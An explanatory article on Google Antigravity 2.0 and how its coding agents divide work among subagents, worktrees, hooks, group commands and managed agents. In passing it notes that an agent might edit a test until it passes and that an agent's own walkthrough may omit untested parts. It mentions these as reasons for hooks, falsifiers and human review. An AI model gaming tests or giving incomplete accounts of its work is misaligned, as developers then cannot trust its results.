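# Google Antigravity 2.0 and the orchestration of multiple coding agents

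## What is Antigravity, and what changed in May 2026?

Google Antigravity is a platform for developing software with AI agents. Google released it in November 2025 as a code editor, and in May 2026 added Antigravity 2.0, a separate desktop application in which one person can run several agents at once. Developers use the platform to write, fix and test programs, and Google now also offers it for research, writing and other office work. It runs mainly on Google's Gemini language models, and paying subscribers can also use some of Anthropic's Claude models. Individuals can use it for free up to a weekly quota.

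### Agents, harnesses and context windows

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, run commands and check the results until it finishes a task. For example, suppose one of a web shop's automatic tests has begun to fail. An order of 50 euros with a 10 percent discount should come to 45 euros, but the program returns 50. The shop's developer asks the agent to find the cause and fix it.

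A language model can only take in and produce text, so a second piece of software, the harness, opens files and runs tests for it. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs an instruction, in a fixed format, to run the test. The harness runs it and returns the error message, "expected 45, got 50". The model then outputs an instruction to open the file that calculates prices, and the harness returns the file's contents. The bug is a line that calculates the discount but never subtracts it. The model outputs a corrected line, the harness writes it to disk if the developer's permission settings allow that, and the test runs again. When the test passes, the model outputs a short report instead of another instruction, and the loop ends.

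Each round of the loop adds text, which model companies count and bill in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the earlier conversation every time, including the accumulated error messages and file contents. The context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, limits how much the harness can send. Fixing one line uses far less than that. But if the discount passes through forty files on its way to the checkout page, an agent that reads all forty fills much of its window with code unrelated to the fault.

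One remedy is to use subagents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for one part of a task, and it has its own context window. In the web shop, the main agent (the one the developer talks to) could start a subagent to search the forty files and find where the discount disappears. The subagent might read 100,000 tokens of code and return two sentences, and only those two sentences would take up room in the main agent's window. *Introducing Google Antigravity 2.0*, Google DeepMind's launch post of May 2026, gives this reason for the feature, saying that subagents handle focused subtasks without "polluting the main agents' context window". Subagents can also work in parallel. Dividing a task among agents, running them, and then combining and checking their results is called orchestration.

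### From Windsurf to the first Antigravity

Antigravity's history begins with Windsurf, a startup that made a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Cascade. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and several of its researchers, and paid $2.4 billion to license its technology. The licence was non-exclusive, according to HackerNoon's *Gemini 3 arrives as Google pushes beyond autocomplete*, so others could keep using the technology. Google did not buy the company itself, and a few days later Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought what remained of it.

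Google released Antigravity alongside its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025, four months after the deal. It was a free public preview for Windows, macOS and Linux, and users could also choose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS as the model.

Google did not say in its announcement whose code the editor used. *Google Antigravity* (Willison, 2025), published on launch day, described it as at first glance "yet another VS Code fork Cursor clone". VS Code is Microsoft's widely used editor, a fork is a separately developed copy of a program's source code, and Cursor is a rival AI editor. Other developers found references to Cascade inside the application and suspected that Google had started from Windsurf. Some of them objected to Google's silence about the code's origin and called the product a "PORK", for proprietary fork.

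The two theories hardly conflict, because Windsurf was a fork of VS Code. The references to Cascade are good evidence that Antigravity came from Windsurf. Willison also noted that Kevin Hou, the engineer who presented Antigravity in Google's introductory video, had come from Windsurf. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, calls the first version "pretty much a clone of Windsurf". Google had paid for a licence to Windsurf's technology, so the strongest complaint is that it didn't tell people what they were installing.

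Willison went on to write that the product was more interesting than it first looked because of its second view. The first version had an editor view and an Agent Manager. The editor view was a conventional integrated development environment (IDE), a program that combines a code editor with tools for running and debugging code. It completed lines as the developer typed and had an agent in a side panel. The Agent Manager showed hardly any code. Developers used it to start several agents, each in its own workspace, and watch their progress. Explaining the design, Google (2025) wrote, "Agents shouldn't just be chatbots in a sidebar". One suggested use was to have an agent reproduce a bug, write a test for it and fix the code while the developer worked on something else.

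To let developers check an agent's work without watching it, Google had the agent produce artifacts as it worked, such as plans, task lists, screenshots and browser recordings. Developers can comment on an artifact much as they would on a shared document, and the agent takes the comment into account without stopping. The agents could also operate a web browser, for instance to open the web shop and try the discount. In a talk published by AI Engineer, the leader of Antigravity's product engineering team called the browser a third surface, alongside the editor and the Agent Manager, and described the change as agents "living outside of your IDE".

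### The announcements of 19 May 2026

At I/O, its annual developer conference, Google turned this one application into a family of products. Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026) lists six additions:

- The Antigravity app, released under the name Antigravity 2.0, is a standalone desktop application for running several agents in parallel and for scheduling tasks in the background.
- The Antigravity CLI is a command-line tool for people who prefer to start and direct agents from a text terminal.
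- The Antigravity SDK is a software development kit with which programmers can build their own agents on Google's harness and run them on infrastructure of their choice.
- Managed agents are agents that Google hosts in isolated Linux environments and that a developer starts with a single call to the Gemini API, the interface through which other programs use Google's models.
- The enterprise connection lets Google Cloud customers link Antigravity to their cloud projects through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.
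- A new version of the AI Ultra subscription, at $100 a month, allows five times as much Antigravity use as the cheaper AI Pro plan.

Some of this displaced older products. For example, the command-line tool replaced Google's Gemini CLI for consumers, according to The Next Web's launch report, *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* (2026).

The app, the command-line tool, the editor and the development kit all run on the same harness, according to *Choosing your surface* (Astrum and Schlangen, 2026), a guide by two of Google's developer advocates. Managed agents and Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, use it too. An agent that fixes the discount test in the desktop app therefore has the same core logic as one that a programmer starts from a script. Google had spent the months before the launch connecting the harness to the systems in which it trains and evaluates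 Gemini, so that it could develop the model and the harness together.

### Why the Agent Manager left the editor

The app is the successor to the Agent Manager, and Google DeepMind explained why it did not just improve the old one. By its account, no graphical application built around agents was on the market in November 2025, and the Agent Manager was meant to prove that one could work "at least for software development". The familiar editor around it made it easier to adopt. But the team had always expected agents to move from coding to general office work, or "knowledge work", partly because models would improve and partly for a commercial reason, that there is "a ceiling to the overall value we can provide users" by speeding up coding alone.

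Google DeepMind expected an agent manager inside a code editor to be "confusing and potentially daunting to those less familiar with code and IDEs". The team was surprised that many people were already using the Agent Manager for tasks other than software development, since the arrangement was "not particularly intuitive".

The new app therefore dropped much of what only programmers need. In the old version, each conversation with an agent belonged to a repository, the folder that holds a program's code and its history. In the app, each conversation belongs to a project, which has its own permissions. A project can include several folders, such as one repository for the visible part of an online shop and another for its server, but it doesn't have to contain any code.

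These are mostly reasons for bringing in new users. The benefit of the split to developers is less obvious. Someone who had the editor and the Agent Manager in one program now has two programs, and Google DeepMind recommended "dual-wielding" them, with the app for directing agents and an editor of the developer's choice for the code. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* suggests beginning a piece of software in the app and switching to the editor or the terminal as it becomes more complex. Astrum and Schlangen likewise recommend the editor for accepting or rejecting an agent's changes line by line. So Google does not treat the app as a full replacement for an editor, at least for difficult code.

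Gergely was much harsher. He found the naming confusing, suspected that Google kept both designs because it couldn't choose between them, and predicted that it would eventually retire the editor and point developers to other companies' products. So far he is about half right. Google still maintains the editor and recommends it to developers. But it has also published extensions that put Antigravity's agent inside Visual Studio Code, JetBrains' editors, Zed and others, as it promised in May, so developers have less need for Google's own editor.

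Google also updates the app more often than the editor. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's notes, lists fifteen releases of the app between 7 October and 9 November. The editor had none in September. Google does not support the editor for enterprise customers, who can get the app and the command-line tool through Gemini Enterprise.

It is less clear whether the editor still includes the Agent Manager. Google DeepMind announced in May that it would remove the manager "in an upcoming release" and leave an editor with an agent in the side panel. Google's general introduction to Antigravity still lists the manager among the editor's features, but its tutorial for the editor shows a code window, a terminal and an agent panel, with no manager.

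Google has expanded Antigravity beyond programming, as it described. Version 2.30.0 of the app, released on 9 November, added a simpler "Knowledge Work" layout for research, writing and everyday tasks, and new users now answer a question about what kind of work they do. That month Google also finished introducing a voice mode and remote agents, which run conversations in the cloud instead of on the user's computer.

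### The products in December 2026

"Antigravity 2.0" is the desktop app's name, whatever its current version number. The editor is now called the Antigravity IDE. Google restarted the editor's numbering at 2.0.1, so both programs have version numbers that begin with 2. Google uses "Antigravity 1.0" for the original application of November 2025, which contained both views.

The development kit is the least mature of the downloadable products. In July, Google (2026) still classed it as alpha software, an early test stage. Its later releases appear in the change log of pub.dev's *antigravity 0.19.0*, an unofficial client for the Dart programming language that follows Google's version closely. Version 1.1.11 of the command-line tool dates from about August, according to NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.11*, and newer versions have probably followed. Managed agents are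 still in preview, based on their version name in Google's *Agente de Antigravity*, the Spanish edition of the documentation.

| Product | Purpose | Newest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity app (Antigravity 2.0) | Directing several agents at once, across projects | 2.31.0, 9 November 2026 |
| Antigravity IDE | Writing and editing code with an agent alongside | 2.6.0, 26 October 2026 |
| Antigravity CLI | Running agents from a terminal, including on remote machines | 1.1.11, about August 2026 |
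| Antigravity SDK | Building custom agents in Python | 0.1.24, November 2026 |
| Managed agents | Running agents on Google's servers through the Gemini API | antigravity-preview-09-2026 |
| Extensions for other editors | Using Antigravity's agent in VS Code, JetBrains, Zed and others | Separate extension for each editor |

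## How does one Antigravity agent divide work among others?

An Antigravity agent starts another agent by calling a tool, much as it does to open a file or run a test. The main agent has tools for defining, starting and managing subagents, and the model decides during the task whether to use them. Users can also ask for subagents.

Suppose the web shop consists of three separate programs, called services, in one repository. The pricing service calculates what an order costs, the checkout service shows the price and takes the payment, and the invoice service prints the bill. The developer asks the main agent to give returning customers a 10 percent loyalty discount.

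### From the request to the report

The main agent first has to find out where each service handles discounts. It could search all three services itself. If it uses subagents, the work goes like this:

1. The main agent defines three subagents. It can choose a role that Google has built in, clone itself with the same prompt and environment, or write a new goal to suit the task.
2. It writes a prompt for each one. The prompt for the invoice service might be: "Find every place that reads or prints a discount. Change nothing. Return file names, line numbers and one sentence on each."
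3. It starts the subagents, which inherit its tool settings and permissions.
4. The subagents search in the background. The main agent doesn't have to wait for them, and the developer can go on talking to it.
5. Each subagent returns a report. The main agent reads the three reports and plans the change.

Google explained most of how an agent divides work in a second launch post in May 2026, which Aha! Mind's *Subagents, Hooks, Scheduled Tasks, Agent Management, Voice, and Much More* reproduces in full. The first version of Antigravity had only one subagent, which operated the browser.

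The prompt in step 2 is important because the subagent doesn't automatically have the main agent's conversation. *Antigravity 2.0* (mcp.directory, 2026) explains that each subagent has an isolated context window. If the developer mentioned earlier that invoices go to customers in two countries with different tax rules, the subagent has no access to that fact unless the main agent puts it in the prompt or in a file.

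Step 4 relies on what Google calls asynchronous task management. Previously, the agent had to wait for slow operations, such as installing software packages, to finish. The harness now moves these operations to a background process, so the agent can write code in the meantime. Subagents can run the same way. A background task starts them, checks on them periodically and copies their responses into the main agent's progress log as they arrive. The task ends when the last subagent has finished.

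### What separate context windows save

Suppose each of the three searches involves reading 60,000 tokens of code, and each report is 2,000 tokens long. These figures are invented for illustration and leave out the prompts, which are short.

| | One agent searches all three services | Three subagents search one service each |
|---|---|---|
| Code read | 180,000 tokens | 180,000 tokens |
| Reports written by the subagents | 0 | 6,000 |
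| Reports read by the main agent | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total processed | 180,000 | 192,000 |
| Text left in the main agent's context | 180,000 | 6,000 |

The main agent's context is thirty times smaller, but the total across all agents rises slightly because the subagents must write the reports and the main agent must read them.

The table counts each piece of text once for every agent that reads or writes it, but the harness resends that text with every later call. If planning and checking the change takes another twenty calls, a single agent would resend its 180,000 tokens of code each time, for a total of 3.6 million. With subagents, the main agent would instead resend their reports, for a total of 120,000. Model companies usually charge much less for repeated text that their servers have stored, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens. Still, a long task benefits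 more from subagents than a short one.

Some users don't think the tradeoff is worth it. In *Has google never heard of the "lossy delegation" problem?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user objects that the main agent now gets summaries of files it used to read directly. The user argues that context windows are large enough to make summaries unnecessary, so subagents waste tokens and produce worse results.

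The point about lost information is sound. Suppose the invoice subagent reports where the service prints the discount but omits that it rounds the result to whole euros. Nothing in its report would lead the main agent to look for the rounding. Asking for file names and line numbers helps, because the main agent can then open the few passages that matter. The point about window size is weaker. A window of a million tokens would easily hold 180,000 tokens of code, but all of that code would stay in the main agent's context for the rest of the task, including the parts unrelated to discounts. A summary makes most sense when nearly everything the subagent reads is irrelevant. A later section discusses whether several agents produce better results than one.

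### Worktrees and projects

Agents can search in parallel fairly safely because searching doesn't change any files. Parallel editing is harder, because if two agents work in the same folder, one may run the tests while the other is halfway through a change, and then spend time investigating a bug that doesn't exist.

Antigravity avoids this with worktrees, a standard feature of Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to their code. A worktree is a second copy of the repository's files in its own folder. It has its own branch, which is a separate line of changes that the developer can later merge into the main one. A user can select "New Worktree" when starting a conversation. When the main agent gives work to several subagents that need isolation, it creates the worktrees itself and removes them afterwards.

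Worktrees separate only the files, so two subagents that test against the same database can still overwrite each other's data. A new worktree also lacks files that Git doesn't track. These often include installed packages, which a subagent may have to reinstall before it can run a test.

If the shop kept its services in three repositories, the developer could add all three folders to one project. By default, a project uses the user's app-wide permissions. For a one-off job, the user can start a conversation without a project.

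### A change to three services

Once the main agent has the reports, it starts three new subagents to make the change. Each one works on one service in its own worktree. All three services use a file in the repository that lists the fields of an order, such as its total and delivery address.

The pricing subagent adds a field called "loyalty discount" to the shared file and defines it as a percentage, so it stores 10 for a returning customer. The checkout subagent adds a field with the same name in the same place but defines it as an amount in euros, because the checkout page has to show customers how much they save. Under that definition, the field should contain 5 for an order of 50 euros. The invoice subagent doesn't change the shared file, but it writes code that works only if the field contains a percentage.

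All three subagents' tests pass. Each subagent wrote its tests on the same assumption as its code, and none of them could see the other worktrees.

Google's launch post explains how Antigravity creates and removes worktrees but not how it merges the branches, so this example assumes that the main agent uses ordinary Git commands. The agent merges the pricing branch first, without trouble. When it tries to merge the checkout branch, Git stops and reports a conflict because the two branches have added different text at the same place in the shared file. Git marks both versions, and the user or the agent must choose between them. The main agent chooses the amount in euros and changes the pricing service to store 5 instead of 10.

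The invoice branch then merges without a conflict, since no other branch has changed the same lines, but its code is now wrong. The invoice service reads the 5 as a percentage, takes 5 percent off 50 euros and prints a bill for 47.50 euros, when the customer has paid 45. Git compares text, so it can't detect this mistake. The main agent finds the mistake by running a test that sends one order through all three services. It then corrects the invoice service, reruns the test and removes the worktrees.

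The conflict that Git reported was the less dangerous of the two, because it stopped the merge. The main agent could have prevented both by writing "the loyalty discount is an amount in euros" into a file at the start and telling all three subagents to read it. *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which four subagents worked from one shared architecture file.

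Google's tutorial *Build a Multi-Language Code Auditor with Parallel Antigravity Agents* adds two more safeguards. A coordinating agent maps the services, identifies their programming languages and writes a plan, then waits for the developer to approve it. Subagents for the different languages audit the services at the same time, others fix the most important problems, and the agents rerun the test suites to check that the fixes haven't broken anything. In the web shop, the developer could have noticed while reviewing the plan that it didn't define the new field.

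### Hooks

A developer could also tell the agents always to run the test that covers all three services. But an instruction in a prompt only works if the model follows it. A hook is more dependable, because the harness runs the developer's script every time an agent reaches a certain point. The launch post lists five such points:

- Before a tool call, a script can change the details of the call. It could, for example, direct every test to a practice database.
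- After a tool call, it can record what happened.
- Before a model call, it can add instructions, such as a reminder that all amounts are in euros.
- After a model call, it can override the rules that determine when the agent exits its loop.
- When the agent is about to stop, it can require further checks or prevent the agent from stopping.

The last of these suits the shop best. The script would run the test for the whole order, and the agent would have to continue until the test passed. This only helps if the test is good and the agent can't edit it to make it pass.

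Developers define hooks in JSON files, either for all their work or for one workspace, and the workspace's hooks take precedence. The rules differ somewhat for managed agents, which Google hosts. According to Google's API documentation, the harness for these agents ignores any decision that a script returns after a tool call, so a hook at that point can format code or keep a log but can't block anything.

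### Scheduled work

Agents can also start at set times. In May Google called this feature Scheduled Tasks, and the app's sidebar now lists it as Automations. The user chooses a schedule, a prompt and a project. Google suggests uses such as a daily summary of proposed code changes and an hourly check on a live website. Each run appears in the sidebar as a conversation, so a developer who finds a problem in the summary can ask the same agent to look into it.

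Users can also type /schedule and describe the timing in ordinary language. At launch, one-time tasks could be scheduled at most 15 minutes ahead, which is enough to check whether a build has finished, but recurring tasks had no such limit. All scheduled agents then ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google said it would look into letting users choose the model.

### Four ways to run several agents

Users can let the main agent divide the work, divide it themselves, write specialised agents in advance, or type a command that starts a group of agents. Google offers at least three such commands.

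| Method | Who divides the work | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | The user | Unrelated tasks |
| Subagents | The main agent, during the task | Searches and parts of one change |
| Custom agents | The user, who writes the role in advance | Jobs that come up repeatedly |
| /boost | The agents, in three set phases | A difficult bug or algorithm |
| /teamwork-preview | A coordinating agent in a team with fixed roles | Projects that take hours or days |
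| /swarm | A group of named agents that exchange messages | Large changes across several worktrees |

The simplest way to divide work is to use separate conversations. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026), which covers version 2.35.1, describes running several at once, each in its own project. The user decides what each agent does and combines the results. This works well if one agent is fixing the discount while another updates the shop's help pages. If the work on the loyalty discount were split among conversations, the developer would have to carry decisions between them by hand.

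A custom agent is a role that the developer writes once and saves. Google added these a few months after subagents. According to i-SCOOP, a website about digital business, each one is a single Markdown file, a plain text file with simple formatting marks. A custom agent for the shop's invoices might look like this:

```
---
name: invoice-tester
description: Tests the invoice service after a change
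commandExecutionPolicy: auto
---
Run the invoice tests. All amounts are in euros.
Report each failure with its file and line number.
Do not edit the tests.
```

The lines between the dashes set how the harness runs the agent. The rest becomes the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every call. In this example, the "auto" setting lets the agent run ordinary test commands without asking, while risky ones such as deleting files still need the developer's approval. The file can also specify a model, a set of tools and the agent's own hooks, which can prepare the environment before the agent starts or run a check before particular tool calls.

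Developers can save the file in their user account or in the repository. If it is in the repository, everyone who works on the code gets the same agent and can review changes to its instructions as they would review code. A developer can choose the agent from a menu and talk to it directly, or a main agent can start it as a subagent. Until the main agent starts a custom agent, its context contains only that agent's short description, so a long list of custom agents takes up little space.

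### The commands for groups of agents

The lightest group command is /boost. Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* divides the command's work into three phases. The agents first settle the goal and a strategy, then carry out the work in parallel and verify it, and finally combine and deliver the results. Google recommends /boost for bugs that are hard to trace, algorithms, complicated restructuring of code, and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of two operations. For example, a shop has a race condition if two customers can both buy the last item in stock by clicking at nearly the same moment.

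The second command, /teamwork-preview, starts an agent team with separate roles for planning, coding, reviewing and other jobs. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) describes how Google built this feature from the subagents, asynchronous tasks and hooks available to any user of the app. A team may run long enough to fill even the coordinating agent's context window, so the coordinator counts the subagents it has started. When the count reaches a limit, the coordinator writes the state of the project to files, ends its background tasks and starts a successor with the same goal and permissions. The successor reads the files and continues the work.

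Subagents can get stuck, for instance in an endless loop. They record their progress in files, and a scheduled task checks when those files last changed. If a file has gone too long without a change, another agent shuts the subagent down and starts a replacement.

At launch, Google offered /teamwork-preview only on the $200 AI Ultra plan and warned that one or two tasks could use up a week's quota. Google's Mohan later announced that all paying users could have it. He mentioned teams of more than 100 subagents and warned that they use many tokens. The team runs on the user's computer, which has to stay awake until the work is done. If the quota runs out, the user can buy more credits and tell the team to continue.

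In November Google Research described how these teams check their work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, reports that several agents try solutions in parallel and automatic checkers, which Google calls falsifiers, determine which ones work. A falsifier can be a set of tests, a simulator or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Each agent gets only the files and tools its part needs. When moving a large program to new code, the team starts on a module only when the modules it depends on compile. The team then checks the result against the original, unaltered tests, which is meant to stop agents from rewriting a test until it passes. Cornelißen presents /boost and /teamwork as new commands, but /teamwork-preview dates from May.

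Google released /swarm, the newest of the three, as a preview in the second week of November, along with its Gemini 4 Carbon model. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a group of named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. Ordinary subagents report to the main agent, which passes information on to other subagents in prompts. On a message board, the pricing agent could announce that it had defined the loyalty discount as a percentage, and the checkout agent could object before either had finished. That would help only if the agents read the board and acted on it.

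The number of commands has confused some users, one of whom asks in *Comments on the new /teamwork-preview?* how /teamwork-preview differs from /goal. The /goal command tells an agent to continue until the task is complete, without asking questions or waiting for anyone to approve its plan, whereas /teamwork-preview starts a team of agents.

### The Orchestrator option

Google added an option called Orchestrator to the app's model menu on 12 November 2026. The option switches between two models during one agent's task. Its name is misleading, because it doesn't divide the task among agents. It is also unrelated to the coordinating agent in /teamwork-preview, which Google also calls the Orchestrator.

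The two models are Gemini 4 Carbon, which is better at long and difficult reasoning, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is faster. *Google Antigravity推Orchestrator 實現AI模型動態切換* (葉, 2026) reports that Carbon investigates the problem and makes a plan, then Hydrogen edits the code and runs the tests. If Hydrogen gets stuck, Carbon takes over again, looks at what went wrong and revises the plan.

Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator* contrasts this with a static router, a program that estimates a task's difficulty from the user's first message and assigns the whole task to one model. However, agents often discover the difficulty later. For example, "the discount is missing from the bill" sounds like a one-line fix. If an agent then finds that the cause is an inconsistency between three services, the router has already assigned the task to the cheap model.

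On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of tasks in a text terminal, Orchestrator used 24 percent less quota and finished 19 percent faster than what 葉 calls traditional methods, without specifying them. The quota saving would be unsurprising if the comparison was with using Carbon for everything, since Hydrogen does part of the work, but more impressive if it was with a good static router. At launch, Orchestrator was available only to AI Ultra subscribers. Developers can instead assign a model to each agent themselves with the Antigravity SDK.

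### Remote agents

Most of these arrangements run on the user's computer. In early November, version 2.29 of the app added remote agents, which run in an isolated environment on Google's servers. HelenTech's *Google Antigravity 2.29 が公開。クラウドで動くリモートエージェントと音声モードを追加* reports that a task continues when the user closes the browser, puts the computer to sleep or switches to a phone.

To set one up, the user creates a remote project and connects it to GitHub repositories. Antigravity copies the repositories into the remote environment when the conversation needs them. A project can include several repositories, but all private ones must have the same owner. Users can also add documents, spreadsheets and folders from Google Drive.

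Remote agents require a personal Google account with an AI Pro or AI Ultra subscription. Companies with Google Workspace or Google Cloud accounts can't start them, which excludes many of the professional teams that would have the most use for long tasks. Google's similarly named Remote Control feature instead lets a person use a browser to direct a session running on their own computer.

### Following and reviewing the work

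A developer running three subagents can't usefully read everything they do, so the app displays a summary of each one. A side pane shows the subagents, their background tasks and the artifacts they produced, and the task list updates as they finish. How much a user sees depends on the layout. Copes notes that the layout for software engineers includes worktrees, code changes and a card for each subagent, while the Knowledge Work layout hides Git, the terminal and the code changes.

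Google lists three main types of artifact for the app: plans, walkthroughs and screenshots. In the web shop, the developer would see the plan first, and could comment that the discount should be an amount in euros. The mistake is easiest to correct at this point, because no subagent has written any code yet. During the work, a screenshot of the checkout page would show whether the discount appears. At the end, the main agent would write a walkthrough explaining what it changed and how it tested the result.

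A walkthrough is quicker to read than the code, but the agent that did the work also wrote the walkthrough. If the main agent never tested an invoice, the walkthrough may not mention invoices. After the merge, the developer still needs to review the code changes and test a complete order, even though all three services passed their tests beforehand.

When Google introduced agent teams in May, it wrote that unsupervised work needs a different interface from supervised work, but that the two interfaces "are the same" for now. It also asked whether developers would test their code less and how it could prevent that.

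### Known failures

Sometimes the subagents don't start at all. In */teamwork-preview command not working*, a forum thread from the summer of 2026, several users got the error "failed to resolve subagent model". One of them got it with two settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6, and with the option to inherit the main agent's model. Another wrote that the command had worked three days before. The harness apparently looked for a model to run the subagent on and found no valid one in the list it had received. Since the command had recently worked and then failed with every model tried, the cause was probably a fault or a change on Google's side. A few forum posts can't show how common the problem was.

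The main agent's model decides whether to delegate, and in other cases it fails to use the available subagents when it should. In *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, a user describes a complex task on which Gemini 3.5 Flash read everything itself until its context overflowed, and then repeated the same tool calls. The thread includes an analysis that seems to come from another AI agent, because it lists define_subagent, invoke_subagent and manage_subagents as tools "in my toolset right now". According to the analysis, Flash could have used the same tools to have one subagent summarise the source files and another check the calculations, and Google is to blame for not building a mechanism that detects such loops. An AI agent's diagnosis of another agent's failure is weak evidence about the cause, but the failure itself is plausible.

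Google had a similar problem with the browser subagent. In the second launch post, it acknowledged that the main agent wasn't good enough at judging when a task needed a browser rather than a web search, and that the browser often got in the user's way. An agent in the app therefore now uses the browser only if the user types /browser, which Google admitted "puts some burden back to the user".

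## How can developers use the same agents outside the desktop app?

Developers can also run Antigravity's agents from a text terminal, from their own Python programs or on Google's servers. All three use the same harness but run it on different computers, which someone has to keep running and secure. The Gemini models always run on Google's servers, so Google receives whatever code an agent reads.

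| | Where the agent works | Who maintains that machine | What the developer controls | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity CLI | The machine whose terminal the developer is using | The developer | Requests and permissions | People who work in terminals or on remote servers |
| Antigravity SDK | Any machine that runs the developer's program | The developer | The whole program around the agent, including its tools | Teams that build agents into their own products |
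| Managed agents (Gemini API) | A Linux sandbox | Google | Instructions, tools, files, model and network rules | Programs that need an agent but have no server for it |
| Managed agents (Google Cloud) | A Linux sandbox, offline by default | Google | Instructions, tools, files and network rules | Companies that already use Google Cloud |

### The command-line tool

Developers start the Antigravity CLI with the command `agy`. Google wrote the tool in Go, according to Agentpedia, a website about AI agents. Go programs usually run without other software installed, which is convenient on a server.

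Suppose the web shop's discount test fails only on a test server that has no desktop. The developer can log in from a terminal, start `agy` in the repository's folder and describe the fault. The agent then reads the files and runs the test on that server, and the developer approves or rejects its commands. Agents in the terminal can also start subagents, according to vibecodehq, a website about coding with AI. But a terminal mostly shows text, so a developer with many agents will probably find them easier to follow in the app.

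Running agents unattended takes more preparation. Many teams have a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which tests every change someone submits. If an agent in the pipeline asks for permission to install a package, nobody is there to answer, so the job may stall. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which commands the agent may run. The safest place to run them is a temporary machine that the pipeline deletes afterwards.

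In October Google released a second command-line tool, `gemini-api`, for scripts, CI pipelines and AI coding agents. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notes, describes it as a beta client that can run managed agents, among other things. An agent started with `agy` works on the files on the machine, while one started with `gemini-api` works in Google's sandbox and has only the files the script supplies or the agent downloads. Since `gemini-api` is meant for coding agents as well as people, an agent in `agy` could use it to hand a job to another agent in the cloud.

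### The Python development kit

The Antigravity SDK lets a program, rather than a person, make requests to the agents. Google's launch announcement, reproduced by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026), recommends the SDK to developers and researchers who want "total programmatic control".

For example, the web shop's support system could start an agent whenever a customer complains about a wrong bill. The agent would need the details of the order, so the developer would write a Python function that looks them up in the shop's system and give it to the agent as a custom tool.

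The developer can also use such functions to set policies. For example, a refund function that rejects anything over 20 euros is more dependable than a limit in the prompt, for the same reason that hooks are. The developer would still have to make sure the agent had no other way to pay out money.

An agent built with the kit can also start subagents, for example to search the invoice service for the fault while the main agent examines the order.

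vibecodehq suggests the kit for teams that need to keep agents inside a private network or behind their own login system. Those teams also have to isolate the agent's commands from the rest of their systems and keep the machine up to date. Because the kit is alpha software, they should expect to revise their code as it changes. A team without such requirements would have less work with managed agents.

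### One call to a managed agent

A program starts a managed agent through the Interactions API, the part of the Gemini API that Google now recommends for both models and agents. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that the older interface still works but won't get new agent features.

The Python program below makes two calls to the agent. The first sends a small file containing the bug from the web shop, where the code calculates a discount but never subtracts it. The second requests a test.

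```python
from google import genai

client = genai.Client()

price_file = """def total(price, percent):
    discount = price * percent / 100
    return price
"""

first = client.interactions.create(
    agent="antigravity-preview-09-2026",
    input="total(50, 10) in /workspace/price.py should return 45. Fix it.",
    environment={
        "type": "remote",
        "sources": [{
            "type": "inline",
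            "target": "/workspace/price.py",
            "content": price_file,
        }],
    },
)
print(first.output_text)

second = client.interactions.create(
    agent="antigravity-preview-09-2026",
    input="Write a test for that function and run it.",
    previous_interaction_id=first.id,
    environment=first.environment_id,
)
print(second.output_text)
```

Google's *Managed agents quickstart* lists three request parameters: the agent's version, the task and the environment, which is Google's term for the sandbox. A program with no files to send can set `environment="remote"`.

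Google then creates a sandboxed Linux machine for the agent and copies `price.py` into it. The machine has four processors, 16 gigabytes of memory, and Python and Node already installed, according to Google's *Build a Daily Tech Digest Agent with Managed Agents*. Files sent as text inside the request, as `price.py` is here, can be at most 1 megabyte each and 2 megabytes in total. For larger projects, Google's *Lingkungan di agen terkelola*, the Indonesian edition of its guide to environments, gives limits of 500 megabytes for a Git repository and 2 gigabytes for files from Google's cloud storage.

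The agent corrects the last line and checks that the answer is 45, as it would in the app. By default it can run commands, search the web and read web pages, and the sandbox adds tools for handling files. On long tasks, the harness compacts the context when it reaches about 135,000 tokens. *Antigravity agent*, Google's main documentation page, says this loses no context. But if compaction works by summarising, as it usually does, some detail will still be lost.

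The call returns the agent's final text, a record of its steps, and identifiers for the conversation and the sandbox. The program prints only the text. The corrected `price.py` is still on Google's server, so the developer has to download it.

In the second call, the program sends both identifiers back. The first identifier restores the conversation, so the agent knows what "that function" refers to. The second restores the files, so the agent tests the corrected version. Google keeps an unused sandbox for seven days.

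A developer can also reuse the sandbox without the conversation. A new agent would then have the corrected file but no record of the first agent's reasoning. This could make the new agent a better reviewer, since it wouldn't start from the first agent's assumptions.

### Saving an agent, and trying one without code

Google's *Cómo crear agentes administrados*, the Spanish edition of its guide to building managed agents, recommends putting an agent's instructions in a file called `AGENTS.md`. The harness loads this file at the start, so a program doesn't have to repeat the instructions in every call. Developers can also add skills, which are files that explain how to do a particular job, such as making slides. Once the setup works, they can save it under a name, and each new run of the saved agent then starts in a fresh sandbox with the same files.

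A saved agent also keeps its model, and later calls can't override it. Google says this is partly to keep behaviour predictable. But Google can still replace the model. It plans to send all requests for Gemini 4 Argon, one of the models it offers for managed agents, to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. According to Releasebot's copy of the notice, Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which can make them slower and more expensive. Developers with an agent saved on Argon should therefore test it again.

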